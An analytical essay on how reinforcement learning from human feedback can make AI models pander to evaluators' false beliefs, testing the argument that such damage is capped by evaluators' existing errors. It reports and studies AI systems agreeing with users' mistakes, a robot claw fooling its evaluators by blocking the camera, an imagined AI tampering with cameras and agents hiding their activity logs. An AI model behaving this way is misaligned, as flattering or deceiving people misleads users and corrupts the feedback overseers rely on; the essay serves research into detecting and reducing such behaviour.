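# Is the damage from AI pandering limited by the errors evaluators already hold?

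## How human feedback trains a model and how a model can win approval it has not earned

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its answers. Developers adopted it because many of the qualities they want in an answer, such as helpfulness or tact, are hard to write as rules a computer can apply, while most people can tell which of two answers they find better. The method became widely known through ChatGPT in late 2022. It is now one part of the process that turns a raw language model into an assistant.

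Training on human feedback pushes a model towards answers that people approve of, and people sometimes approve of false answers. A false answer can win approval by agreeing with what its evaluator already believes. On an optimistic view, the harm from this is limited, because agreement can mislead training only where evaluators are already wrong.

### From comparisons to a trained model

Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the standard method into three steps. Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict the next piece of text from a very large amount of writing. At this stage, the model continues text rather than answering questions. When Lambert gave one the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplied the name and then continued with unrelated fragments of web text. Developers therefore first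 train the model on questions paired with good answers until it replies as an assistant would, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

Next, developers collect comparisons. An evaluator is a person, or an AI model standing in for one, whose judgements of answers developers use to train a model. The evaluator sees a question with two answers and picks the better one, even if both are wrong. Some interfaces also ask how much better it is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers commonly reduce the reply to a bare choice before training on it. The bare choice doesn't record the evaluator's reason, so picking an answer because it is accurate produces the same data as picking it because it flatters the evaluator's opinion.

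A model writes far more answers during training than people could ever read. Developers therefore fit a reward model to the evaluators' choices: a second model, usually adapted from a language model, that takes in a question and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The usual basis for the fit is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons that dates from 1952. It makes the chance that answer A beats answer B depend only on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

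P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. It equals one half when the scores are level and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and the chance that A wins is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Scores of 12 and 11 would give the same 73%. Fitting finds the scores that make the recorded choices most probable, so if evaluators pick A over B in 73 of 100 comparisons, A's fitted score will be about one point higher than B's.

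This formula scores answers by how often evaluators choose them, not by whether they are true. Accurate answers score higher when evaluators tend to choose them, but if 73 evaluators in 100 choose a false answer over its correction, the false answer scores one point higher.

In the last step the model writes answers to a large set of questions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The score is only a stand-in for quality, and a model that chases it without restraint drifts into answers that score well and read badly. Developers therefore hold the model near its starting point with a penalty. In the notation of Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training looks for the model π that maximizes

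average of r(x, y) − (1/β) × KL(π ‖ π_base)

where x is a question, y is an answer that π gives to it, and π_base is the model as it stood before this step. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities of the model's answers have moved from where they began, and it is zero if nothing has moved. The number β sets the optimization pressure, meaning how strongly training pushes towards high-scoring answers. A large β makes the penalty cheap and lets the model travel a long way in search of a better score. (Lambert writes the same trade-off with β multiplying the penalty, so that a large β in the textbook means less pressure.)

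A developer can also use the scores to choose what users see, without training the model further. In best-of-N selection, the developer draws N answers from the model, scores them and shows the user the highest-scoring one. If four answers score 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the user sees the one that scored 0.7. N has the role of β here, because a larger draw is more likely to contain an answer with an extreme score, whatever the reason for that score.

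Human choices are no longer the only source of reward. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists human preferences, AI evaluators and outcomes that a computer can verify, such as whether a program passes its tests. When a sound test sets the reward, a model gains nothing by agreeing with anyone. But much of what people ask an assistant has no such test, so a person or a model must still judge the answer. Replacing people with AI evaluators does not remove bias. Lambert notes that GPT-4, as a judge, favoured longer answers and answers that resembled its own.

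### Pandering and attitude change

The correct answer to "Can a flu shot give you the flu?" is no. The injected vaccine contains no live virus, though it can cause a sore arm or a slight fever. Suppose an evaluator believes that the shot can cause flu, perhaps because they once fell ill a few days after having one, and a model answers that some people do catch a mild flu from it. The evaluator picks this answer over the accurate one because it matches what they already believe.

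Pandering is giving the answer that fits what the evaluator already believes, whether or not it is true. AI researchers call it sycophancy, though many also use the word for flattery and excessive emotional support. A pandering model's answer can still be correct. If an evaluator knows that a flu shot cannot cause flu, the model will correctly agree, but it will also agree with an evaluator who believes the shot can cause flu.

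Attitude change means moving an evaluator to a belief, or a degree of confidence, that they did not hold before. Suppose an evaluator starts with the correct view of the flu shot. The model argues fluently, with plausible-looking statistics, that the shot often causes flu, and the evaluator is convinced and picks that answer. The evaluator did not bring this error to the task. Someone who goes from 60% to 90% sure that the shot causes flu has also undergone attitude change, even though they already thought it probably did. Attitude change can also correct a mistake, as when a clear explanation persuades someone that the shot does not cause flu.

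To pander, a model only has to guess what the evaluator thinks, and the wording of a question often reveals this ("I got flu from my last shot, is that common?"). The guess is easiest when the same person asks the question and judges the answer. Lambert relays a question from the researcher John Schulman about whether one person should do both, given the risk of sycophancy. If the judge is someone else, an answer that suits the questioner's opinion wins only when the judge shares that opinion, finds the case for it convincing, or likes agreeable answers in general.

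### Evidence that evaluators' choices reward agreement

Early evidence comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on four tasks: commenting on a text the user claimed to like or dislike, standing by an answer when questioned, answering after the user had suggested an answer, and discussing a poem the user credited to the wrong poet. All five adjusted their responses to match what the user seemed to believe or want. When the user asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. A wrong suggestion from the user cut accuracy by up to 27%.

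To test whether human choices could cause pandering, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of crowdworker comparisons collected by Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more empathetic, and a logistic regression to estimate how strongly each feature predicted the evaluator's choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

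The researchers then wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and compared a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception with answers that corrected it. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers also mostly preferred the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to someone else's misconceptions, without internet access. The human results therefore measure how well an outsider can tell a convincing falsehood from the truth, which is somewhat different from measuring whether evaluators reward answers that pander to their own beliefs.

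Best-of-N selection, which keeps the answer the reward model scores highest, reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy measured, while reinforcement learning on the reward model's scores increased two. When Claude 2's reward model was used to choose the best of 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic, about 75% of the chosen answers on the hardest misconceptions were still sycophantic. An ideal scorer that always ranked truthful answers first would have left about 25%.

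Newer models have replaced the ones in the study, but they still behave this way. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites a 2025 measurement across seven model families in which, when users simply stated their opinion, models agreed with a wrong belief 63.7% of the time on average. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined the comparisons and separated agreement that the user's claim deserved from agreement that it did not. They measured how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable of the pair than the less agreeable. The gap was 10.6 points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in votes from the website Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a set of comparisons from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right. But on mistaken claims about morals and personal relationships, it was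 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and slightly negative in Community Alignment. The choice of judges and the instructions they receive seem to matter more than any general human preference for agreement.

Most of the habit may start before models are trained on human comparisons. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three open models. By the end of supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy score they had after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of 9 comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. However, the models were small, and larger models that had themselves gone through preference training wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so human approval may have had an indirect influence. Such influence can be hard to detect. *Sycophantic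 Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model picked up sycophancy from comparisons between other models' answers, although no single example looked sycophantic. Filtering out suspect examples failed unless it removed a large part of the data.

Evaluators' choices are thus one of several sources of pandering, and on average a modest one. They still matter because optimization can enlarge a small bias in the reward, as Shapira and colleagues show. Giving approval more weight can also increase pandering, as happened with a commercial model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and three days later began to withdraw it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model "noticeably more sycophantic". The update had added a reward based on users'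 thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to the company's explanation, quoted in Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the changes weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The users who clicked were judging answers to their own questions, which is the arrangement in which pandering is easiest.

### The dispute over what approval does to evaluators

Critics of training on approval argue that a model which gains from approval will shape the people who give it, so that their feedback drifts away from the truth. Ajeya Cotra raised a form of this worry in a 2021 essay, which Sharma and colleagues took as a starting point. The worry there is that training on human judgements may exploit those judgements and produce answers that appeal to evaluators but are wrong. Optimists answer that researchers have measured AI models' power to persuade and found it weak.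 Critics reply that a model need not persuade anybody, because it can win approval by pandering to beliefs that evaluators already hold. The existing-errors argument is a response to that reply, reconstructed here from points that different people have made. On this argument, pandering is easy, but it can corrupt feedback only where evaluators are already mistaken, because an answer that fits a true belief is true. To create new errors, a model would have to change evaluators' minds, which is hard.

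## The argument that pandering is limited by what evaluators already get wrong

Written out in steps, the existing-errors argument runs as follows:

1. A model that panders gives the answer that its evaluator already believes.
2. An answer that matches a true belief is true.
3. So pandering can win approval for a false answer only where the evaluator is already mistaken.
4. To win approval for any other false answer, a model would have to give the evaluator a new false belief, which is attitude change.
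5. Attitude change is hard.
6. So training on approval corrupts feedback mostly where evaluators are already mistaken.

Steps 1 to 3 are a matter of logic, but step 5 is a claim about people and needs evidence. Step 4 relies on an easily missed assumption that evaluators have a belief about every question and approve only of answers that match it.

Different people have defended different parts of this argument. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt came close to defending step 3 in the comments under a 2023 forum post, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model*. Greenblatt argued that human feedback fails mainly where labellers, even with an AI's help, cannot recognise a bad answer. Since ordinary people can recognise blatant sycophancy, Greenblatt reasoned, it would mostly go away if developers told labellers to avoid it and showed them examples. In a later experiment discussed in the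 same thread, fine-tuning a model against sycophancy on multiple-choice questions left very little of it, which supports Greenblatt's argument in an easy case. Greenblatt added that none of this shows people would catch subtler cases.

The idea that minds are hard to change is much older. Hoffer (1951), in *The True Believer*, held that propaganda mostly justifies opinions its audience already has. In an interview with Upworthy Science, *In The Fake News Era, Are We Too Gullible?*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier similarly described demagogues as "surfing on pre-existing public opinion" rather than shaping it. But Mercier's scepticism is mainly about mass persuasion. Mercier told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, that people mostly ignore messages they disagree with when they can't tell where the messages come from or argue back, but that they do change their minds in conversation.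 A good argument can quickly talk them out of a wrong answer to a logic puzzle, for example. An AI assistant converses with its users, so Mercier's evidence about mass persuasion supports step 5 less than it first seems.

### The counting proof

A model that always panders gives whatever answer the evaluator believes. It is therefore wrong on exactly the questions that the evaluator is wrong about, so its error rate equals the evaluator's.

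Suppose an evaluator is mistaken about 50 of 1,000 questions. If the model always gives the answer the evaluator believes, it gives 950 true answers and 50 false ones, an error rate of 5%. Suppose also that the evaluator gives feedback by choosing between the true answer and a false one on each question, and that wherever they are mistaken, the false answer is the one they believe. If they always choose the answer they believe, 950 choices favour the truth and 50 favour a falsehood.

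A model that panders only some of the time, and otherwise tells the truth, gives false answers to only some of the 50 questions that evaluators get wrong. The seven model families in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* agreed with wrong beliefs at rates from 46.6% to 95.1%. At those rates, a model would give between 23 and 48 false answers to the 50 questions, or about 32 at the average rate of 63.7%. Stronger optimization pressure could raise the number to 50 but no higher.

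Training on approval pushes a model towards always answering b(x), though a model that always does so is an extreme case. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) calls such a model a human simulator, because it predicts what a person would believe and reports that. The paper contrasts it with a direct translator, which reports what the person should believe given all the information the model has. The two do equally well in training if evaluators never make mistakes, but the human simulator does better if they do, because it reproduces their mistakes.

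*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this argument. In the paper's setup, an answer earns a reward of 1 if it matches the evaluator's best guess and 0 otherwise. If the evaluator's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every model that earns the highest possible reward in all conditions answers with the evaluator's best guess instead of its own. The theorem is discouraging for anyone who wants an honest model, but an optimist can read it as a limit on the damage from pandering, because the best-rewarded model copies the evaluator's mistakes and adds none.

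In practice, a model may not learn all of its evaluators' errors. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) trained strong "student" models to imitate the labels of weaker ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI that is more capable than they are. Larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. This benefit seemed to depend on how hard the errors were to imitate. A popular misconception is probably easy to imitate, since a language model has read it many times.

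Theorists have also derived a bound for this kind of training, which *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) extends to a wider class of models:

error of student ≤ error of teacher − (misfit − ε)

Misfit measures how far the student's predictions depart from the teacher's labels, and ε is a leftover term that is small in favourable conditions. A student that copies its teacher perfectly has a misfit of zero, so its error can exceed the teacher's by at most ε. If the misfit is larger than ε, the student is more accurate than its teacher. This is the strongest form of the existing-errors argument, because the evaluator's error rate becomes an upper limit and a good student's error falls below it. However, the bound covers students that learn to imitate labels, while a model that learns to maximize approval can look for answers that the evaluator never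 proposed.

If evaluators' existing errors do limit the damage from pandering, developers can measure that limit by quizzing evaluators. Twenty wrong answers out of 400 would put the error rate at 5%, give or take about two points. Developers can also lower the limit by letting evaluators look things up, which might reduce their mistaken beliefs from 50 in 1,000 to 20 and cut the maximum from 5% to 2%. Pooling several evaluators' choices would lower it further, as long as they don't share the same mistakes. Attitude change has no such limit, since a model that talked an evaluator out of 100 of their 950 true beliefs would triple their mistakes from 50 to 150 and could then continue with the other 850.

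### The cost of a ceiling to a well-informed model

The proof compares the model with its evaluator, but how the model would have done without pandering matters just as much. If the evaluator gets 50 of the 1,000 questions wrong, pandering improves a weak model that would otherwise get 80 wrong. It causes a strong model that would otherwise get 10 wrong to make five times as many errors.

*BASIL* (2025) compared models' probability estimates with those that the rules of probability require. Moving towards the user's view increased the error of models that had already shifted their estimates too far in response to evidence. It usually reduced the error of models that had shifted too little, but only by accident.

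Maskin and Tirole's *The Politician and the Judge* (2004) models the same trade-off in elections. The public chooses between two policies, and the popular one is right with probability p, which is at least one half. An official knows which policy is right but cares most about re-election, and so always picks the popular one. The public then gets the right policy with probability p, as it would if it decided by referendum. Pandering adds no errors to those the public would make on its own, but the official's knowledge goes unused. The loss is greatest on technical questions, where p tends to be low. If learning the facts takes effort, such an official also has little reason to learn them, but good reason to pay for opinion polls.

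A pandering model can be just as useless when asked for advice. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* imagines someone asking such a model for an important insight. The model replies that "All problems are caused by your outgroup", meaning the people the questioner already dislikes.

### What the proof takes for granted

The proof assumes a fixed set of questions, one right answer to each, and an evaluator whose beliefs do not change. It also assumes that approval depends only on whether an answer matches the evaluator's belief. Using the number of errors to measure harm requires the further assumption that all errors are equally harmful.

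A model that can influence which questions come up can increase its share of false answers even if the evaluator acquires no new false beliefs. Suppose the 50 questions that the evaluator gets wrong start to come up five times as often as the others. Then 250 of every 1,200 answers are false, or about 21%. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) describes the same problem in reward models, where an agent can get high scores by seeking out situations that the reward model wrongly classes as good. In a simulated navigation task, some reward models had wrongly learned that it was good to keep going past the goal.

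Christiano and colleagues give a more worrying example, an imaginary AI that guards a diamond. It searches for a plan that will look good to people on camera, and tampering with the camera is one way to do that. Even if ordinary plans hardly ever fool anyone, the search can find a plan that does.

Evaluators who get every training question right may still make mistakes on other questions. Friedl and colleagues prove that, in that case, a method that selects only for performance may produce a model that copies the evaluators' judgement. A quiz on the training questions would put the limit on damage from pandering at zero, but such a model would repeat the evaluators' mistakes on new questions.

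Some questions have no single right answer, so t(x) doesn't exist. Shapira and colleagues warn that on politics, a model that mirrors its users' views can contribute to echo chambers. There are no errors to count there, so the proof puts no limit on that harm. On other questions, b(x) doesn't exist. Most evaluators have no belief about an obscure tax rule, for example, and they will tend to approve whichever answer sounds better.

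A model's agreement can also strengthen a person's existing beliefs. In a study reported by Cheng (2025), people discussed a real conflict from their own past with an AI model. Sycophantic replies left them more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to repair the relationship, and they rated those replies as better. Becoming surer of a mistake does not increase the number of mistaken beliefs, but it makes a person more likely to act on the mistake. Here a single reply both panders and changes an attitude, without needing to be very persuasive. A perfectly rational evaluator would give no weight to agreement from a model that always agrees, but the people in the study evidently gave it some.

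Some errors also do more harm than others. Believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia does almost no harm, but believing that aspirin is safe for a child with flu could be fatal, because aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare disease of the brain and liver. Shapira and colleagues name medicine and law as fields where agreement can reinforce dangerous decisions.

Suppose pandering to a trivial error does 1 unit of harm and pandering to a dangerous one does 500. If an evaluator makes 48 trivial errors and 2 dangerous ones in 1,000 judgments, the error rate is 5%, and a model that panders to all of them does 1,048 units of harm. An evaluator who makes 100 trivial errors in 1,000 judgments has twice the error rate, but pandering to them does only 100 units of harm, less than a tenth as much. If training corrects 40 of the first evaluator's trivial errors, the error rate falls from 5%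 to 1%, but the harm falls by only 4%, to 1,008 units.

The proof still gives a ceiling on the damage if developers add up the harm from each error instead of counting errors. But they would have to know which false beliefs their evaluators hold and what each could lead to. A quiz on 400 of the 1,000 questions, chosen at random, would miss both dangerous mistakes more than a third of the time. The harm also grows with the number of users. A false belief about aspirin may do little harm while one evaluator holds it, but a model that learns the belief can repeat it to everyone who asks.

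Finally, agreement with people's beliefs was only one of several features that predicted their choices in Sharma and colleagues' data, so evaluators can prefer a false answer for its style even when their own belief is correct. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that a bad answer can also slow training if it scores above the model's current average, even when the best answer scores higher. The model raises its score by moving towards the bad answer and may then stall there.

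A model may also defer to something other than the evaluator's beliefs. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that models defer to users even when no approval is at stake, and also revise their answers in response to claims from outside sources. They argue that models give a user's assertion more weight than the evidence supports. If so, when a user states a false claim just to test the model, the model may agree with it even though neither of them believes it. Training on approval should discourage this, since the tester will reject the answer, but the example shows that a sycophantic model's errors need not match its evaluator's.

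### Two senses of error

A defender of the argument can answer many of these objections by saying that the evaluator was already in error. Someone who prefers the better-written falsehood, or who trusts a camera that can be fooled, has judged badly. Whether this answer works depends on what counts as an error.

"Error" can be used in a narrow sense, to mean a false belief about the question being judged, or in a wide sense, to mean any flaw in judging, including haste, missing information and poor weighing of evidence. An evaluator makes an error only in the wide sense if they know that a flu shot cannot cause flu but skim a long answer and miss the sentence claiming that it can.

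*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a 2017 robot experiment that shows why the difference matters. Researchers used human feedback to train a robot claw to grab a ball. The claw instead learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so it appeared to be holding the ball, and the evaluators approved. They got their false belief about where the ball was from the camera view and had not held it beforehand.

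The evaluators had no existing error in the narrow sense, yet their feedback was still corrupted. The defender could say that their attitudes changed, but then changing them was easy, and step 5 fails. If the defender counts the evaluators' limited view as an existing error, the defender can keep the claim, but only by broadening "error" to include anything that might lead an evaluator to approve the wrong thing.

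An evaluator who never holds a false belief can still be misled by missing information. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024) analyses a case in which a person judges an AI agent by its activity log and finds the log empty. The agent may have stopped at once, or it may have done something harmful and hidden the record. Suppose that stopping is worth 0, the hidden action is worth −10, and the person gives the hidden action a 20% chance. They will value what happened at −2 on average. If the agent did hide something, that value is 8 too high, even though 20% may have been a reasonable estimate.

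In the narrow sense, the existing-errors argument is informative because it implies that a quiz can reveal where feedback will go wrong and that teaching evaluators the facts will correct the feedback. The robot claw is a counterexample, so the argument is false in general, though it may hold for simple factual questions on which evaluators already have firm opinions.

In the wide sense, the claim is close to true by definition, because anyone who approves a false answer over a true one has judged wrongly. Feedback is therefore corrupted only where evaluators err, but this puts no useful limit on how often they err. Suppose the evaluator with 50 false beliefs has two minutes per question, and a skilled model offers wrong answers that are hard to fault. The evaluator might approve 300 of them. The limit on corrupted feedback is then 30% instead of 5%, and a more skilled model could raise it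 further, even if the evaluator started with the same beliefs.

The argument is most tempting when someone uses the wide sense of "error" to show that the limit must hold and the narrow sense to suggest that it is low. Greenblatt's version avoids this. A labeller who "can't correctly identify negative outputs" is in error in the wide sense, and Greenblatt didn't claim that such cases are rare. To find out how rare they are, developers would have to test evaluators, with their usual time and tools, against the most convincing false answers a model can produce. The result would be only a lower bound on the limit, since a later model might produce more convincing answers.

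## How training turns a slight preference for agreement into a large one

If 55 evaluators in 100 prefer an answer that agrees with a user's false belief, and the other 45 prefer a correction, a model trained on their choices can end up agreeing with such users almost always. The reward model learns from those choices to score agreement slightly higher, and the next stage of training pushes the model towards whatever scores higher, even if the margin is small. Shapira and colleagues worked out when this happens and when training has the opposite effect.

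### How scores reshape a model

Training trades a higher average score against a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If it finds the best possible trade, the trained model's probabilities are

π(y | x) = π_base(y | x) × exp(β r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer y by the exponential of β times its score. Dividing by Z(x), the average of these multipliers over the starting model's answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. In this idealized form, training makes some existing answers more common and others rarer, but adds no new ones.

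Suppose a question has two possible answers, one that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. If 55% of evaluators prefer the answer that agrees, the Bradley–Terry model gives it a score advantage of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(0.20β), where β measures how strongly training favors higher scores. If the model initially agrees 20% of the time, its odds of agreeing are 0.25. At β = 10 the multiplier is about 7.4, which raises the odds to 1.86, so the model agrees 65% of the time. If 55% of evaluators preferred the correction instead, the same training would reduce agreement to about 3%.

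| Optimization pressure (β) | Agreement if evaluators favour it 55 to 45 | Agreement if evaluators favour correction 55 to 45 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | 0.5% |

A 55 to 45 split is plausible. In the comparisons that Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. But those figures include cases where the user was right, so they don't measure a preference for false answers.

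The result also depends on the starting model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses the term "preference collapse" for an extreme case in which the starting model gives one answer 99% of the time, evaluators are evenly split, and the trained model still gives that answer 99% of the time. A model that already panders before evaluators rate its answers can therefore continue to do so after training. But a model that almost always gives the true answer at first has little agreement to amplify. If it agrees only 0.1% of the time at first, the same 55 to 45 preference brings it to about 5% at β = 20, compared with 93% for the model that started at 20%.

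### The direction of the change

Most questions have many possible answers with many different scores. For this general case Shapira and colleagues prove that

change in agreement = Cov(A, exp(βr)) / Z

where A is 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for one that doesn't. The covariance, taken over the starting model's answers, is positive if agreeing answers tend to have larger multipliers. In the example at β = 10, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (7.44 − 1), or 1.03, and Z is 2.29. Dividing gives 0.45, which is the rise from 20% to 65%. The theorem holds for any feature of an answer, so A could equally stand for politeness or length.

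When optimization is weak, exp(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the result becomes simpler:

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × (average score of agreeing answers − average score of correcting answers)

Here p is how often the starting model agrees. The difference in the last bracket is the reward tilt, which is how much higher the reward model scores agreeing with a false belief than correcting it. Weak optimization increases pandering if the tilt is positive and reduces it if the tilt is negative. For the two-answer example at β = 1, the approximation gives a rise of 3.2 percentage points, close to the exact 3.4.

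Strong optimization is less predictable because a few answers with extreme scores can outweigh the average. Suppose every correction scores 1. Of the agreeing answers, 99 in 100 score 0, but one in 100 is unusually convincing and scores 10. Agreeing answers average only 0.1, so the tilt favours correction, and at β = 0.1 agreement falls from 20% to about 19%. But at β = 1 agreement rises to 95%, because the rare answer's multiplier is about 22,000 while a correction's is 2.7.

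Shapira and colleagues give an opposite example, in which strong optimization reduces pandering because a rare, very high-scoring correction outweighs many mediocre answers that agree. Since strong optimization can either increase or reduce pandering, an evaluator who usually prefers the truth is good protection only against weak optimization. Under strong optimization, the outcome depends on whether the highest-scoring answers are true.

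### From evaluators' choices to a tilted reward

Shapira and colleagues trace the reward tilt to mixed pairs, in which evaluators choose between an agreeing answer and a correction. Only these pairs can show which type evaluators prefer, because the other pairs contain two answers of the same type. The mixed-pair bias statistic is the average, over all mixed pairs, of the log-odds ln(P/(1 − P)), where P is the share of evaluators who choose the agreeing answer in a given pair. If the Bradley–Terry model correctly describes the evaluators' choices and there are enough comparisons, this statistic equals the reward tilt.

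Agreement can win most comparisons with corrections and still have the lower average score, because the score averages log-odds. For example, 80% of a model's agreeing answers might be polished and beat a correction 65% of the time, while the other 20% are crude flattery and win only 5% of the time. Agreement then wins 53% of comparisons with corrections, but its average log-odds are 0.8 × 0.62 − 0.2 × 2.94, or about −0.09. Training at β = 10 nearly eliminates the crude flattery, and the polished kind raises agreement from 20% to 99% of the model's answers.

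Real choices never fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly. For that case the paper proves a weaker guarantee:

reward tilt ≥ mixed-pair statistic − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

where ε is the average error in the fitted choice probabilities on mixed pairs and δ is a margin that keeps all those probabilities away from 0 and 1. If they all lie between 10% and 90%, then δ is 0.1 and an average error of one percentage point subtracts 0.11. A statistic of 0.20 would still guarantee a positive tilt. With an error of two points it would not, which means that a preference as slight as 55 to 45 can get lost in a poor fit, or even come out reversed.

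A separate experiment offers some support for thinking in log-odds. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* trained 15 models on comparisons in which one model wrote all the preferred answers and another wrote all the rejected ones. The log of the ratio of the two writers' sycophancy rates strongly predicted how sycophantic the trained model became. When both rates are low, that log is close to the mixed-pair statistic. If the preferred writer agrees 20% of the time and the rejected writer 10%, the log ratio is 0.69 and the mixed-pair statistic is 0.81.

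### How often reward models favour the false answer

To find out how common a positive tilt is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from public tests and added pressure from a user. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer, such as a hesitant guess that unused muscle can turn into fat. In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. A language model wrote 128 answers to each prompt, half under an instruction to support the user's view and half under an instruction to put accuracy first. Public reward models, trained on human comparisons, then scored all the answers.

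The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged the model than when the user made a suggestion. It was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, so a larger reward model did not help in that range.

Shapira and colleagues then tested whether the tilt predicts how selecting high-scoring answers changes pandering. They divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt, had a different language model write N answers to each, and kept the one with the highest score. As N grew, pandering became more common on the prompts with a positive tilt and less common on the rest. The same model also pandered more after reinforcement learning than before.

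Best-of-N replaces the weight exp(βr) with U^(N−1), where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than the given answer. Selection therefore depends on an answer's rank, not the size of its lead. If every agreeing answer scores even slightly above every correction, a model that agrees 20% of the time will have an agreeing answer selected whenever it writes at least one. That happens 59% of the time with four draws and 97% with 16. If every correction scores slightly higher instead, an agreeing answer is selected only when all the draws agree, which happens about once in 600 questions with four draws.

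The experiment tests the mechanism better than it measures how much real evaluators are to blame. The same reward model measured the tilt and picked the winners, so some of the match was inevitable. The new evidence is that a tilt measured on one model's answers carried over to another's. The instruction to agree probably also made answers warmer and more confident, and the paper acknowledges that reward models may have been scoring the tone. One of its example prompts asks for the model's favourite colour, which is not a matter of fact. The 30–40% is a share of prompts in which a user pushes back or offers an opinion, not of everything people ask.

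Newer reward models do somewhat better, but still have the problem. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested each of five reward models on questions where it had scored the right answer highest when the user offered no opinion. After the user suggested a wrong answer, the four recent models favored it in 24% to 58% of cases, and the older one in 63%.

This is a problem for the argument that evaluators' existing errors limit the damage. The reward model, which stands in for the evaluators during training, erred on these questions only when a user expressed an opinion, so quizzing it on the questions alone would not have revealed the error.

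### What the amplification means for the argument

The optimist is right that optimization magnifies an existing bias rather than creating one, and that more optimization is good where the bias favours the truth. On the 60–70% of prompts where the reward models in the experiment did not favour agreement, selection made the model more truthful.

But the damage depends more on how often a majority of evaluators is wrong than on how often the average evaluator is. Suppose the model starts out giving the false answer to 20% of 1,000 questions, and 45% of evaluators are mistaken about each question, with a different 45% each time. The average evaluator is wrong on 45% of questions, but the majority is always right, and training at β = 20 leaves the model giving about 5 false answers. Now suppose instead that 55% of evaluators are mistaken about the same 50 questions and nobody is mistaken about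 the other 950. The average evaluator is wrong on only 2.75% of questions, but the trained model gives false answers to about 47 questions, or 4.7%.

A model trained on many people's choices can be wrong more often than the average person who trained it. The counting proof does not cover this case because it compares a model with a single evaluator. A looser limit still holds if evaluators always choose the answer they believe. A false answer can win a majority only if at least half of the evaluators believe it, so the majority's error rate can be at most twice the evaluators' average error rate. It can come close to that limit when evaluators share misconceptions, but will stay far below it if they make different mistakes.

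Even the looser limit fails if evaluators lean towards agreement for some other reason. Shapira and colleagues note that a person may choose the agreeing answer because it seems kinder to the user, without sharing the user's belief. Reward models can also overgeneralize. When people on both sides of an issue prefer answers that support them, a general preference for agreement best fits their choices. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that this could happen even with evaluators who do nothing wrong. If users in the data are mostly right, evaluators will have good reason to reward agreement, but the reward model may learn to reward agreement itself, including when users are wrong.

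The direction can also change while the evaluators stay the same, because developers often add several rewards together. Suppose the main reward has a tilt of −0.2 and a reward based on users' clicks has a tilt of +0.3. If the click reward is given half weight, the total tilt is −0.05 and training reduces pandering. At full weight, the total is +0.1 and training increases it. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in 2025 may have been an example.

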